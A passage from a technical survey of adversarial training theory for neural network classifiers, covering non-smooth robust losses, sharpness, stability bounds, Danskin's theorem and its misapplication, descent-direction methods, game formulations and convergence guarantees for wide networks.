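Rafique, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Convex Min-Max Optimization*, avoid solving the inner problem at every step, but they require the loss to be concave in the adversary's variable. This is true when the adversary chooses a mixture of a few fixed data distributions, because the average loss is linear in the mixing proportions, but generally not when the adversary changes the pixels of a network's input.

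The robust loss of a ReLU network may not even be weakly convex. Take a single unit, $f(x)=\max(0,wx)$, with the squared loss, $x=y=1$ and perturbation radius 0.1. For negative $w$ the output is 0 and the robust loss is 1. For small positive $w$ the robust loss is $(0.9w-1)^2$. At $w=0$ the slope drops from 0 to $-1.8$, and weak convexity rules out such a drop. Every negative $w$ is also a stationary point with a loss of 1, against a minimum of 0.01, so gradient descent started there never moves.

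### How the radius changes the landscape

In 2019, an experiment by Vinay Prabhu and colleagues suggested that adversarially trained networks sit in sharper parts of the loss surface. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, made the first systematic study of how the radius shapes that surface. They derived the bound on gradient jumps with the extra term $2\varepsilon L_x$, and for ReLU networks they added two constants for the jumps that the units themselves cause.

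They illustrate the effect with one input, $x=1$, and the loss $\ln(1+e^{\theta x})$ for a single weight $\theta$. The adversary increases the input when $\theta$ is positive and decreases it when $\theta$ is negative, so at $\theta=0$ the slope jumps by the radius $\varepsilon$, from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. At radius 0.6 the slope is positive on both sides, and training moves through the kink towards negative weights. At radius 1.2 the slope jumps from $-0.1$ to $1.1$, so the minimum is at the kink.

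Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering, and they looked for it in ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR10 with PGD. In the first 2,000 updates, a larger radius made the gradients smaller and kept the network near its starting weights, with a high error, for longer. In the last 2,000 updates, a larger radius made the gradients larger. Ordinary training ended with gradients near zero, while the weights of adversarially trained networks were still fluctuating.

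The slow start resembles the zero-weight solution of linear models. Small networks trained at a large radius can fail completely because all the ReLU units in one layer output 0 for every training input. The earlier layers then receive no gradient, and the network gives the same answer for every input.

Large gradients at the end of training can mean that training failed to converge to a critical point, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret them, or that the weights are close to a minimum at a kink. The envelope's gradient would distinguish the two cases. Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't, because it only limits how often large gradients occur. After many steps, the probability of a gradient longer than $\gamma\varepsilon L_x$ is below $4/(\gamma^2-2\gamma+4)$, which is 1 at $\gamma=2$ and about 5% at $\gamma=10$.

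Liu and colleagues measured curvature by estimating the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. These eigenvalues grew with the radius, even when divided by the typical size of the loss. The researchers also moved the weights a short distance in opposite directions and compared the resulting attacks. The attacks stayed similar along random directions but differed much more along the direction of greatest curvature, where the robust error also rose sharply. This supports the idea that sudden changes in the worst input make the surface rough.

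Their remedy is to start training with a small radius and increase it to the target value, either linearly or along a cosine curve. A periodic version restarts the radius and the learning rate twice, saves a network at the end of each period and combines the three networks' predictions. The table gives the robust test error, in per cent, under the strongest of the five attacks they tried.

| Training | Constant radius | Cosine schedule | Linear schedule |
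|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, radius 0.4 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR10, VGG, one network | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR10, VGG, three networks | 56.6 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18, one network | 57.3 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18, three networks | 51.0 | 50.5 | 50.7 |

LeNet and VGG are older convolutional networks, and the CIFAR10 radius is 8/255. On MNIST, the schedule alone removes almost three points of error and makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. On CIFAR10, it helps by about one point or less in most rows. The six-point gain for ResNet18 comes almost entirely from the restarts and the combination of three networks, which work nearly as well at a constant radius.

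### Two measures of sharpness

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is often called the sharpness. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, argue that it grows with the radius of an l2 attack. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label of the attacked input $x_i'$, and let $\bar w=w/\|w\|_2$. Differentiating the closed form of the robust logistic loss twice gives the Hessian

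$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i'x_i'^\top+\frac{\varepsilon p_i}{\|w\|_2}\big(I-\bar w\bar w^\top\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the curvature with the attacked inputs held fixed. The second appears because the attack turns as the weights turn.

Yamada and colleagues evaluate this where the gradient of every example is zero. There the first term vanishes, $p_i=\tfrac12$, and the sharpness is $\varepsilon/(2\|w\|_2)$, which grows with the radius if $\|w\|_2$ stays fixed. But this condition forces every attacked input to be zero, so every training input, times its label, must be the same vector of length $\varepsilon$. A dataset can meet the condition at one radius at most, so the theorem can't compare two radii on the same data.

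The conclusion can still be right where the proof doesn't apply. For the two examples used earlier for the zero-weight threshold, $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $x=-3$ with label $-1$, the curvature of the robust logistic loss at its minimiser is 0.05 at radius 1.1, 0.21 at radius 1.5 and 0.25 at radius 1.9. Below radius 1, where no minimiser exists, the curvature falls towards 0 as the weights grow.

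Experiments by Yamada and colleagues are consistent with this. In logistic regression on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, the three largest eigenvalues grew almost linearly with the radius, while random noise of the same size hardly sharpened the loss. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, plots of the loss around the trained weights became narrower as the l-infinity radius rose. On CIFAR10, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images rose from 5 percentage points without an attack to 22 at radius 16/255. A larger radius also makes the task harder, so this doesn't show that sharpness caused the wider gap.

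Feng and Paudice seem to find the opposite. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using the squared loss and gradient descent on the full training set. They used FGSM attacks for the l-infinity norm and, separately, a set of l2 attacks. Near a minimum with curvature $s$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta s$, so the iterates move away if $s>2/\eta$. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in ordinary training the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss, rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. They named this the edge of stability. In Feng and Paudice's adversarial training, the sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below $2/\eta$.

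The changing training data alone don't explain this. When Feng and Paudice replaced the attack with small random changes at every step, the sharpness of a convolutional network behaved as it does in ordinary training.

To explain the decline they analyse a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the objective

$$\min_{x,y}\ \max_{|\delta|\le c}\ \ell\big((x+\delta)y\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. This is adversarial regression on one example with input and target 0, where the prediction for input $z$ is $y(x+z)$. Without an attack, every point with $x=0$ or $y=0$ is a minimum, and gradient descent from a suitable start ends at $x=0$ with a large $y$ and a sharpness just under $2/\eta$. With an attack, the adversary can cause a loss whenever $y$ is nonzero, so only the points with $y=0$ are minima. Their sharpness is $(|x|+c)^2$,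 which could be large, but the proof shows that the final $x$ is at most of order $\sqrt\eta$. The limiting sharpness is therefore at most of order $\eta+c^2$, far below $2/\eta$ when $\eta$ and $c$ are small. The result holds for small step sizes $\eta$ under a mild condition that keeps gradient descent away from the boundaries between the pieces of the loss.

The attack removes the sharp minima in this model because they are sensitive to the input. At every remaining minimum, the output doesn't depend on the input, which adds no loss only because the target is 0. The output of a network that has to tell images apart must depend on the input, so the model shows a possible mechanism but doesn't explain the experiments.

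The two papers differ in almost everything that affects the answer:

| | Yamada and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Logistic regression; ResNet18 in experiments | Four kinds of neural network |
| Loss | Logistic or cross-entropy | Squared |
| Attack while the weights vary | Responds to the weights | Stays fixed |
| Comparison | Between radii | Over time, against $2/\eta$ |

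The third row matters most for the theory. Feng and Paudice hold the adversarial examples fixed, as is common, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. Their measure can understate the curvature of the robust loss but not overstate it, because the robust loss is never below the loss on the fixed examples and equals it at the current weights. The difference between the two therefore has a minimum there and curves upwards. At the special point in Yamada and colleagues' theorem, the fixed-example sharpness is zero, and all the sharpness they calculate comes from the attack changing with the weights.

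The results are therefore compatible, but the definition doesn't explain every difference between them. Feng and Paudice list Liu and colleagues among those who hold the examples fixed, yet the eigenvalues Liu measured grew with the radius. The loss probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Under cross-entropy, ordinary training can drive the loss and its curvature almost to zero, so an adversarially trained network, which keeps making errors, looks sharp by comparison. Under the squared loss, curvature remains even at a perfect fit, and full-batch training pushes it up to $2/\eta$. A direct test would change only the loss and the batch size.

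### Kinks and generalisation

Kinks may also affect how well a robust network does on new data. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one of its $n$ training examples hardly changes the trained model's loss on any input. The average gap between training and test loss can't exceed this change. Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that for smooth nonconvex losses, $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent give a gap of order $T^q/n$ for some $q$ below 1, so enough data makes the gap negligible.

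The argument compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. When both runs take a step on a shared example, smoothness limits how much farther apart their weights can move, in proportion to their current distance, but this limit fails at a kink. In the one-weight example, suppose the weights are 0.999 and 1.001 and both runs take a step of size 0.1 on the same data point. The weights become 1.017 and 0.979, so the distance grows from 0.002 to 0.038. For the robust loss, each step on shared data can increase the distance by as much as $2\varepsilon L_x$ times the step size, however close the runs are.

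Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, build on an earlier bound for adversarial training, of order

$$T^q\varepsilon+\frac{T^q}{n}.$$

The first term grows with the radius and the length of training, and more data doesn't remove it. This is consistent with robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy starts to fall midway through training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. But a large upper bound doesn't prove that the gap is large. Wang and colleagues compare several such bounds for one pass over the data with a convex loss. One by Yue Xing, Qifan Song and Guang Cheng doesn't depend on the radius, and its data-independent part grows only like $\sqrt T$. The bound from Wang and colleagues does grow with the radius and also depends on how much the gradients vary across the data.

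Xiao and colleagues remove the extra term with the Moreau envelope. They add a second copy of the weights, $u$, and minimise

$$\min_u\ \min_w\ \Big\{F(w)+\frac p2\|w-u\|_2^2\Big\},$$

where $p$ is larger than the weak convexity constant. This has the same global solutions as the original problem. The inner problem over $w$ has kinks but is strongly convex, so one example can move its solution only by an amount of order $1/n$. The outer problem over $u$ is smooth. Training alternates between a number of ordinary adversarial steps on $w$, with the penalty included, and a move of $u$ part of the way towards $w$. If the inner steps come close enough to the solution, the bound on the gap is of order $T^q/n$, with no term in $\varepsilon$.

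In their experiments, the method stopped robust test accuracy from falling late in training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The table shows the accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. TRADES is a training loss that penalises a network for changing its prediction when the input changes.

| Training | Robust loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
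| Stochastic gradient descent | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| Envelope method | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, extra data | 58.4% | 59.5% |
| Envelope method, extra data | 59.1% | 62.8% |

The gain is about three points with TRADES but less than one with the standard robust loss, while the extra data add about seven or eight points with either method. Averaging the weights over training works about as well as the envelope method. Xiao and colleagues show that this averaging is the limiting case of their method as $p$ tends to 0, where their proof no longer applies. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the gain comes from removing the kinks. They also name the assumption of weak convexity as a limitation, and the assumption fails for the ReLU networks that most practitioners train.

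## Does the gradient at the worst-case input reduce the robust loss?

Adversarial training updates the weights as if the attacked inputs were fixed. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s.

As before, let $\ell_\delta(w)$ be the loss at the changed input, and let $g_\delta$ be its gradient with respect to the weights at $w$. Suppose that this gradient varies continuously with both $w$ and $\delta$, and that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, as a norm ball is. Let $\Delta^*(w)$ contain every worst change, meaning every $\delta$ that attains the robust loss $\phi(w)$. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of the robust loss when the weights move from $w$ in a direction $h$ is

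$$\phi'(w;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(w)}h\cdot g_\delta.$$

If several changes tie for worst, the one whose loss grows fastest along $h$ takes over as soon as the weights move.

If there is only one worst change, the slope in any direction $h$ is $h\cdot g_\delta$, so the robust loss has gradient $g_\delta$. A short enough step along $-g_\delta$ then lowers it.

If several changes tie for worst and every $\ell_\delta$ is convex, the subgradients of $\phi$ at $w$ are the gradients at those changes and all weighted averages of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a form of the theorem that covers this case. The gradient at any one worst input is therefore a subgradient, which is how *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the theorem. A short enough step against this gradient moves the weights closer to any given point with lower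 robust loss, but it may raise the robust loss.

If there are ties and the losses are not convex, even that assurance fails. Take a single weight, with $\ell_\delta(w)=w\delta-w^2$ and $-1\le\delta\le1$, so that $\phi(w)=|w|-w^2$. At $w=0$ every $\delta$ ties and $\phi$ has a local minimum of 0, but $\phi(w)<0$ wherever $|w|>1$. This could not happen in a convex problem, where every local minimum is global.

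### A false corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion. By their corollary, if $g$ is the gradient at any worst input and is not zero, then $-g$ is a descent direction for the robust loss. Their proof puts $h=g$ into Danskin's formula and finds a slope of at least $\|g\|_2^2$, so the loss rises along $+g$. For a function with a gradient, this would mean that it falls along $-g$. At a kink it doesn't, since $|w|$ rises in both directions from zero. The direction that matters is $-g$, and there the formula gives

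$$\phi'(w;-g)=-\min_{\delta\in\Delta^*(w)}g\cdot g_\delta.$$

This is negative only if $g$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every other worst input.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) pointed out the error in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* and gave a counterexample in which the gradient step raises the robust loss at any learning rate. Their co-author Cevher gives a simpler example in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, using the loss $w\delta$ with $-1\le\delta\le1$ at $w=0$. Every $\delta$ gives the same loss at that point, so every $\delta$ is a worst case. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, so a gradient step makes $w$ negative, which raises the robust loss $|w|$. This example is a slightly unfair test of the corollary, because $w=0$ is the minimum and no direction lowers the loss.

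The same failure can occur in a linear classifier even when a better direction exists. Let the only training input be $x=(1,0)$ with label $+1$, the weights $(1,0)$, the l-infinity radius 0.6 and the loss logistic. The adversary lowers the first coordinate to 0.4. The second coordinate has zero weight, so every change to it between $-0.6$ and $0.6$ gives the same loss. Suppose the attack returns the corner $(0.4,\,0.6)$. The gradient step then adds some multiple $s>0$ of this vector to the weights. When $w_1>0$, the robust margin is $0.4w_1-0.6|w_2|$, so the step reduces it from $0.4$ to $0.4-0.2s$. Every step size therefore increases the robust loss, although raising $w_1$ alone would have reduced it.

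### Danskin's descent direction

The theorem also gives the steepest descent direction, which is the unit vector $h$ that minimises the largest $h\cdot g_\delta$ over the worst inputs. It points opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients at those inputs. If that vector is zero, no direction lowers the loss to first order. Latorre and colleagues call the result Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. In practice they replace the full set of worst inputs with several found by an attack, and solve a small quadratic problem for the averaging weights.

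In the example above, the attacked inputs at the two extremes are $(0.4,\,0.6)$ and $(0.4,\,-0.6)$. The shortest average of them is $(0.4,\,0)$, so DDi raises only the first weight. With a step size of 1 the robust loss develops as follows:

| Update | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the corner (0.4, 0.6) | 0.513 | 0.546 | 0.465 |
| DDi | 0.513 | 0.488 | 0.464 |

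The bad step has almost no lasting effect on the robust loss. It moves the second weight off zero, which breaks the tie, and the next gradient step reverses the increase in loss.

Exact ties between worst-case inputs with different weight gradients are also rare. Under the conditions of the theorem, the robust loss has a gradient at almost every weight vector, and wherever it has one, all the worst-case inputs share the same weight gradient. Training that starts from random weights will hardly ever land exactly on a point where the gradient doesn't exist. Near-ties matter more, because training steps have nonzero length. If the second-worst input's loss is lower by $e$ and the gap closes at rate $r$ along the step, that input becomes the worst one after a distance of $e/r$.

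Near-ties seem common in neural networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly concentrated, but the inputs PGD reached were about as far apart as random points in the box. Cevher reports the same pattern, with perturbations from different starts staying well apart.

On CIFAR10, DDi raised robustness faster and more stably than PGD training in the early stages. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* limits that result to networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using statistics of the current batch. For ReLU networks with batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still performs better, and Latorre and colleagues admit that "current theory is unable to explain this". Most people use networks of this kind for images, so DDi has so far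 done more to correct the theory than to improve training in practice.

An independent test on text gave less favorable results. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews and attacked them with four programs that swap or misspell words. Some training methods make a model so overconfident that changing a word barely affects its probabilities, so the attack can't tell which changes help. To avoid this, the researchers rescaled the model's scores while searching for attacks, then tried the resulting texts on the original model.

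| Accuracy under attack, % | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDi, plain attack | 39 | 57 | 61 | 67 |
| DDi, rescaled attack | 32 | 18 | 23 | 23 |
| No adversarial training, rescaled attack | 32 | 19 | 21 | 21 |

The model in the last row used the standard training objective with normalised gradients. DDi's advantage disappears under the rescaled attack. PGD training gave much the same result, so the problem isn't specific to DDi. Word swaps are very different from the smooth, continuous changes that the theory covers, so the test gives evidence about how robust the resulting models are but doesn't show whether DDi finds better directions.

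### When the attack misses the worst input

Danskin's theorem concerns exact maximisers, and PGD finds only approximate ones. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which presents the theorem without the uniqueness condition, acknowledges that it doesn't strictly apply to approximate maximisers but notes that training works anyway. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version for approximate optimisers, but the proof uses sets of near-maximisers. A single near-maximiser is not enough, for the same reason that a single exact maximiser isn't.

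Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is a global one on some smaller perturbation set, so a gradient step taken there makes progress against an adversary confined to that set. That is true if the maximum is unique on the smaller set, but the step can still raise the worst-case loss over the full set. In the one-weight regression example, with $x=y=1$ and radius 0.1, take $w=1.05$. The worst perturbation is $+0.1$, where the loss is 0.024 and the gradient is $0.341$, so training should lower the weight. But $-0.1$ is also a local maximum, with a loss of 0.003 and a gradient of $-0.099$. If the attack stops there, the gradient step raises the weight, moving it away from 1, where the robust loss is smallest.

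PGD with small steps from a uniformly random start stops at the wrong end about 26% of the time. The average update is still in the right direction, and with small learning rates training settles near 0.995, where the robust loss is 0.0109 against a minimum of 0.01.

An attack can also stall. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that a substantially suboptimal attack can mislead the weight update. For example, with the loss $\max(0,wx)$ and $w=1$, an attack that starts at $x=-0.5$ doesn't move because the input gradient is zero. The weight gradient there is also zero, so training stops even if the attack is allowed to reach $x=1$, where the loss is 1. On samples of under 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, Liang and colleagues also found that AutoAttack's default step limits, which are usually far higher than those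 used in training, often end the search before it has found its best input.

The errors do most harm when the network can adapt to them. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR10 in three ways and tested each one at radius 8/255:

| Training | Unchanged images | FGSM attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
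| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classifies attacked images better than unchanged ones, a sign that it has learned to recognise the attack's output. One-step attacks produce a narrow set of inputs, and the network can lower its training loss by making that one step miss the worst-case input. Random misses like those in the one-weight example largely average out, but training can exploit systematic ones. PGD from random starts is harder to exploit, and in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training. This is evidence that the updates work against PGD, but it doesn't show that the exact robust loss falls as fast.

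### Taking turns

Even with an exact attack, adversarial training fails if the model adapts too fully to each attack before the next one. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues treat training as a game in which the two sides take turns making their best response. The adversary attacks the current linear classifier, and the defender then trains a new one to optimality on the attacked data, using the hinge loss and an l2 penalty.

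They call an input feature non-robust if the radius is at least the size of its class mean. Suppose one feature equals $0.1$ for label $+1$ and $-0.1$ for label $-1$, the radius is $0.2$, and the penalty is $w^2/2$. If the weight is positive, the attack moves the feature to $-0.1$ for label $+1$, and the best response is $w=-0.1$. The attack then moves the feature to $0.3$, and the best response becomes $w=0.3$. The weight alternates between these two values forever. The robust objective is 1.035 at $w=-0.1$ and 1.075 at $w=0.3$, while its minimum is 1, at $w=0$.

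At $w=0$, every change the adversary can make gives the same loss. Only a shift of exactly 0.1, which moves both classes to zero, makes $w=0$ the defender's best response. This pair of choices is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The robust loss also has its kink at $w=0$, where a weighted average of the gradients is zero although the gradients at both ends of the interval are not. An attack that always uses its full budget never makes the 0.1 shift.

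Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that all equilibria have the same classifier, which puts no weight on non-robust features. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the alternating procedure keeps a substantial share of the weight on them and never converges. Substituting the closed-form attack into the objective before minimising avoids this, because the result is an ordinary convex minimisation whose solution puts no weight on those features. In their synthetic experiment, the alternating procedure reached perfect accuracy on unchanged data and 0% under attack.

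This result is less relevant to everyday adversarial training, which usually takes one gradient step per attack. For a linear model, that step is exactly a subgradient step on the closed-form objective. With a step size of 0.01, the weight in the example stays within about 0.003 of zero once it gets there. The gap between the two procedures in the experiments presumably comes from fitting the model for many steps to each round of attacks. In high dimension, even small oscillations can add up, as in Feng and Paudice's dataset, on which every constant step size fails.

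Training examples can also push the weight in opposite directions. Without an attack, the two earlier examples, $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $x=-3$ with label $-1$, both raise a positive weight. At radius 1.5, the attack moves the first input to $-0.5$, so that example now lowers the weight while the other still raises it. The two effects balance at $w=0.91$. With a step size of 1, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.86 and 1.19 if the examples are in separate batches, but stays at 0.91 if they are in the same batch. In January 2026 researchers presented a training method that looks for examples that set up such cycles and puts them in the same batch. Smaller steps also shrink the cycle, so this is more a matter of efficiency than a flaw in the objective.

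### An adversary with the wrong goal

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the objective used in adversarial training. The defender wants a low error rate under attack and the adversary wants a high one, so the game is zero-sum. Because the error rate has no useful gradient, practitioners replace it with the cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the error after division by $\ln2$. Minimising this bound is sound for the defender, but the adversary maximises the same bound, and raising an upper bound on the error need not cause an error.

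Their example has $K$ classes. With $K=10$, suppose one allowed change to the input gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.1 each. The cross-entropy is 2.21, but the classification is still right. Another allowed change gives the correct class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The cross-entropy is only 0.71, but the classification is wrong. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy picks the first change, which causes no error. This mismatch can't happen with two classes, because the cross-entropy then depends only on the margin.

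Robey and colleagues let the adversary maximise the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct one. For each wrong class $j$ it solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ f_w(x+\delta)_j-f_w(x+\delta)_y$$

and keeps the best result over all $j$. If that value is positive, the input is misclassified, and if it is negative, no allowed change causes an error. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum. The method, BETA, runs a separate attack for every wrong class, which means nine per image on CIFAR-10. Robey and colleagues report that it matches AutoAttack as a test of robustness, gives trained networks about the same robustness as standard methods, and avoids robust overfitting.

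The guarantee for examples with a robust cross-entropy below $\ln2$ holds whichever goal the adversary has, so the claim that the usual formulation voids all guarantees is too strong. The mismatch matters when the loss stays above $\ln2$ on many examples, as it does on CIFAR-10.

The new formulation also has a drawback. The defender no longer minimises the maximum of its own loss over $\delta$, so neither Danskin's theorem nor the rule that a maximum of convex functions is convex applies. Suppose the correct class always scores 0 and the other two classes score $\delta$ and $-1-2\delta$, with $-1\le\delta\le1$. Each of the other two can reach a score of 1, the first at $\delta=1$ and the second at $\delta=-1$. Because they tie, the slightest change in the weights can determine which $\delta$ the adversary chooses, and the defender's cross-entropy then jumps between 1.33 and 1.41. The ordinary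 robust cross-entropy is the larger of the two and has no jump. For a linear classifier with three or more classes, the new formulation therefore replaces a convex training problem with a discontinuous one.

A neural network's robust loss is already non-convex in the weights, so the better-aimed attack may be worth using despite its drawbacks. Robey and colleagues saw no robust overfitting with their method and take this as a sign that the adversary's mismatched loss causes it. But the envelope method of Xiao and colleagues also stopped robust accuracy from falling late in training, and its adversary still used the usual loss, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

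## What can be proved about adversarial training of wide or two-layer networks?

The guarantees for neural networks discussed so far show only that training reaches a stationary point, where the robust loss may still be high. Stronger results exist for networks with a very large width $m$, the number of units per layer. The output of such a network is a sum of many small contributions, so training can change the output a lot while hardly moving any single weight. This is called lazy training. A lazily trained network is almost linear in its weights, which makes the robust objective almost convex.

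### Near-linearity at every perturbed input

Consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$f_W(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

where each $a_r$ is $1$ or $-1$ and never changes, and each $w_r$ starts as a random normal vector. Let all inputs, including the perturbed ones, have length 1, and let $\sigma$ be smooth with first and second derivatives between $-1$ and 1. If training moves the weights from $W$ to $V$, Taylor's theorem gives

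$$\big|f_V(x)-f_W(x)-\nabla_W f_W(x)\cdot(V-W)\big|\le\frac{\|V-W\|^2}{2\sqrt m},$$

where $\|V-W\|$ is the Euclidean distance over all the weights together. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $x$, so the bound holds at every perturbed input at once. The gradient has a length of order 1 at any width, so moving the weights a distance $R$ can change the output by an amount of order $R$. The nonlinear part is at most $R^2/(2\sqrt m)$, which for $R=10$ and a million units is 0.05.

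If the loss is convex in the output and its slope never exceeds 1, the robust loss is weakly convex with constant $1/\sqrt m$. Unlike in the two-weight network, the same constant holds for all weights, because the second layer is fixed.

### Competing with the best nearby weights

Let $W^*$ be the weights with the lowest robust objective within a distance $R$ of the start, and let $F^*$ be that lowest value. At each step an attack returns a changed version of every training input. Training then takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the average loss $L_t$ over those inputs. The goal is to bring this loss within $\rho$ of $F^*$:

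1. On the changed inputs, $W^*$ has a loss of at most $F^*$, because $F^*$ already allows for the worst changes.
2. Let $D$ be the distance from the current weights $W_t$ to $W^*$, and $g$ the gradient of $L_t$ at $W_t$. Near-linearity gives $g\cdot(W_t-W^*)\ge L_t(W_t)-F^*-D^2/(2\sqrt m)$.
3. The step changes $D^2$ by $-2\alpha\,g\cdot(W_t-W^*)+\alpha^2\|g\|^2$, and $\|g\|$ is at most 1.
4. With $\alpha=\rho/2$ and $m\ge4R^4/\rho^2$, every step taken while $L_t(W_t)$ exceeds $F^*+\rho$ lowers $D^2$ by at least $\rho^2/2$.

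Since $D^2$ starts at no more than $R^2$ and can't become negative, the loss on the attacked inputs reaches $F^*+\rho$ within $2R^2/\rho^2$ steps. For $R=10$ and $\rho=0.1$ this takes at most 20,000 steps and a width of 4 million. The guarantee applies to the best step of the run, which may not be the last.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved a result of this kind with a width of order $R^4/\rho^2$. They also covered ReLU networks with $H$ trained layers, using an algorithm that projects the weights back into the ball around their starting values after each step. That theorem needs a width of order $R^9H^{16}/\rho^7$, and at least of order $d^2$. For $R=1$, $H=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, with constants set to 1, the first bound is about $7\times10^{11}$ units per layer.

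Neither theorem shows that $F^*$ is small. For two-layer networks, Gao and colleagues use kernel models to study whether it is. The derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at the starting weights, are fixed functions of the input. In the limit of infinite width, these derivatives define the neural tangent kernel. Gao and colleagues assume that functions in this kernel's function space can fit every training label to any desired accuracy, at every allowed change to the input. A wide enough network then has weights that fit the labels in this way within a distance $R$ of its starting weights, and $R$ doesn't depend on the width. Adversarial training therefore drives the loss on the attacked inputs below $\rho$.

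The kernels of many activation functions can approximate any continuous function, so the assumption often holds. But $R$ may be very large. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation results are in general exponential in the input dimension. They work out the width explicitly for squared ReLU units, and it grows like $(1/\rho)^{cd}$ for some constant $c$.

Part of the extra size is unavoidable. Gao and colleagues compare networks by VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a class of classifiers can assign every combination of labels. A VC dimension of order $n\log n$ is enough to fit any labels on $n$ points. Fitting the labels even when each point is moved by a fixed distance requires a VC dimension of at least order $nd$.

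### Removing the exponential width

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, reduced the required width from exponential to polynomial for two-layer networks with ordinary ReLU units, under an l2 attack and with no projection step. They had to handle the dimension in two places.

One step that had required exponential width was showing that the network is nearly linear in its weights. A ReLU unit has a kink, so the error of the linear approximation depends on how many units switch on or off, and that number is small only with high probability over the random initialization. To cover all inputs at once, the proof checks a fine grid of about $\exp(d\ln m)$ inputs, so the failure probability at each must be below about $\exp(-d\ln m)$. Earlier bounds on this probability shrank so slowly with $m$ that the proof needed exponential width. Zhang and colleagues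 prove a failure probability of order $\exp(-c\,m^{1/3})$, for which a width somewhat above $d^3$ suffices.

The other was the existence of a robust network near the start. Instead of relying on a general approximation theorem, Zhang and colleagues construct a robust function directly. Let the training inputs have length 1 and lie at least $s$ apart, with $s>2\varepsilon$. A changed version $\tilde x$ of $x_i$ satisfies $x_i\cdot\tilde x\ge1-\varepsilon^2/2$. It is at least $s-\varepsilon$ away from any other training input $x_j$, so $x_j\cdot\tilde x\le1-(s-\varepsilon)^2/2$. The gap between these two bounds is $\Gamma/2$, where

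$$\Gamma=s(s-2\varepsilon).$$

Let $q$ be a polynomial close to 1 above the gap and close to 0 below it. Then the function $\sum_i y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x)$ is close to $y_i$ wherever the adversary can move $x_i$. The degree of $q$ depends on the gap and the accuracy but not on $d$, because $q$ acts only on inner products. A network near its random start can represent this function if its width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\rho)^{1/\Gamma}$.

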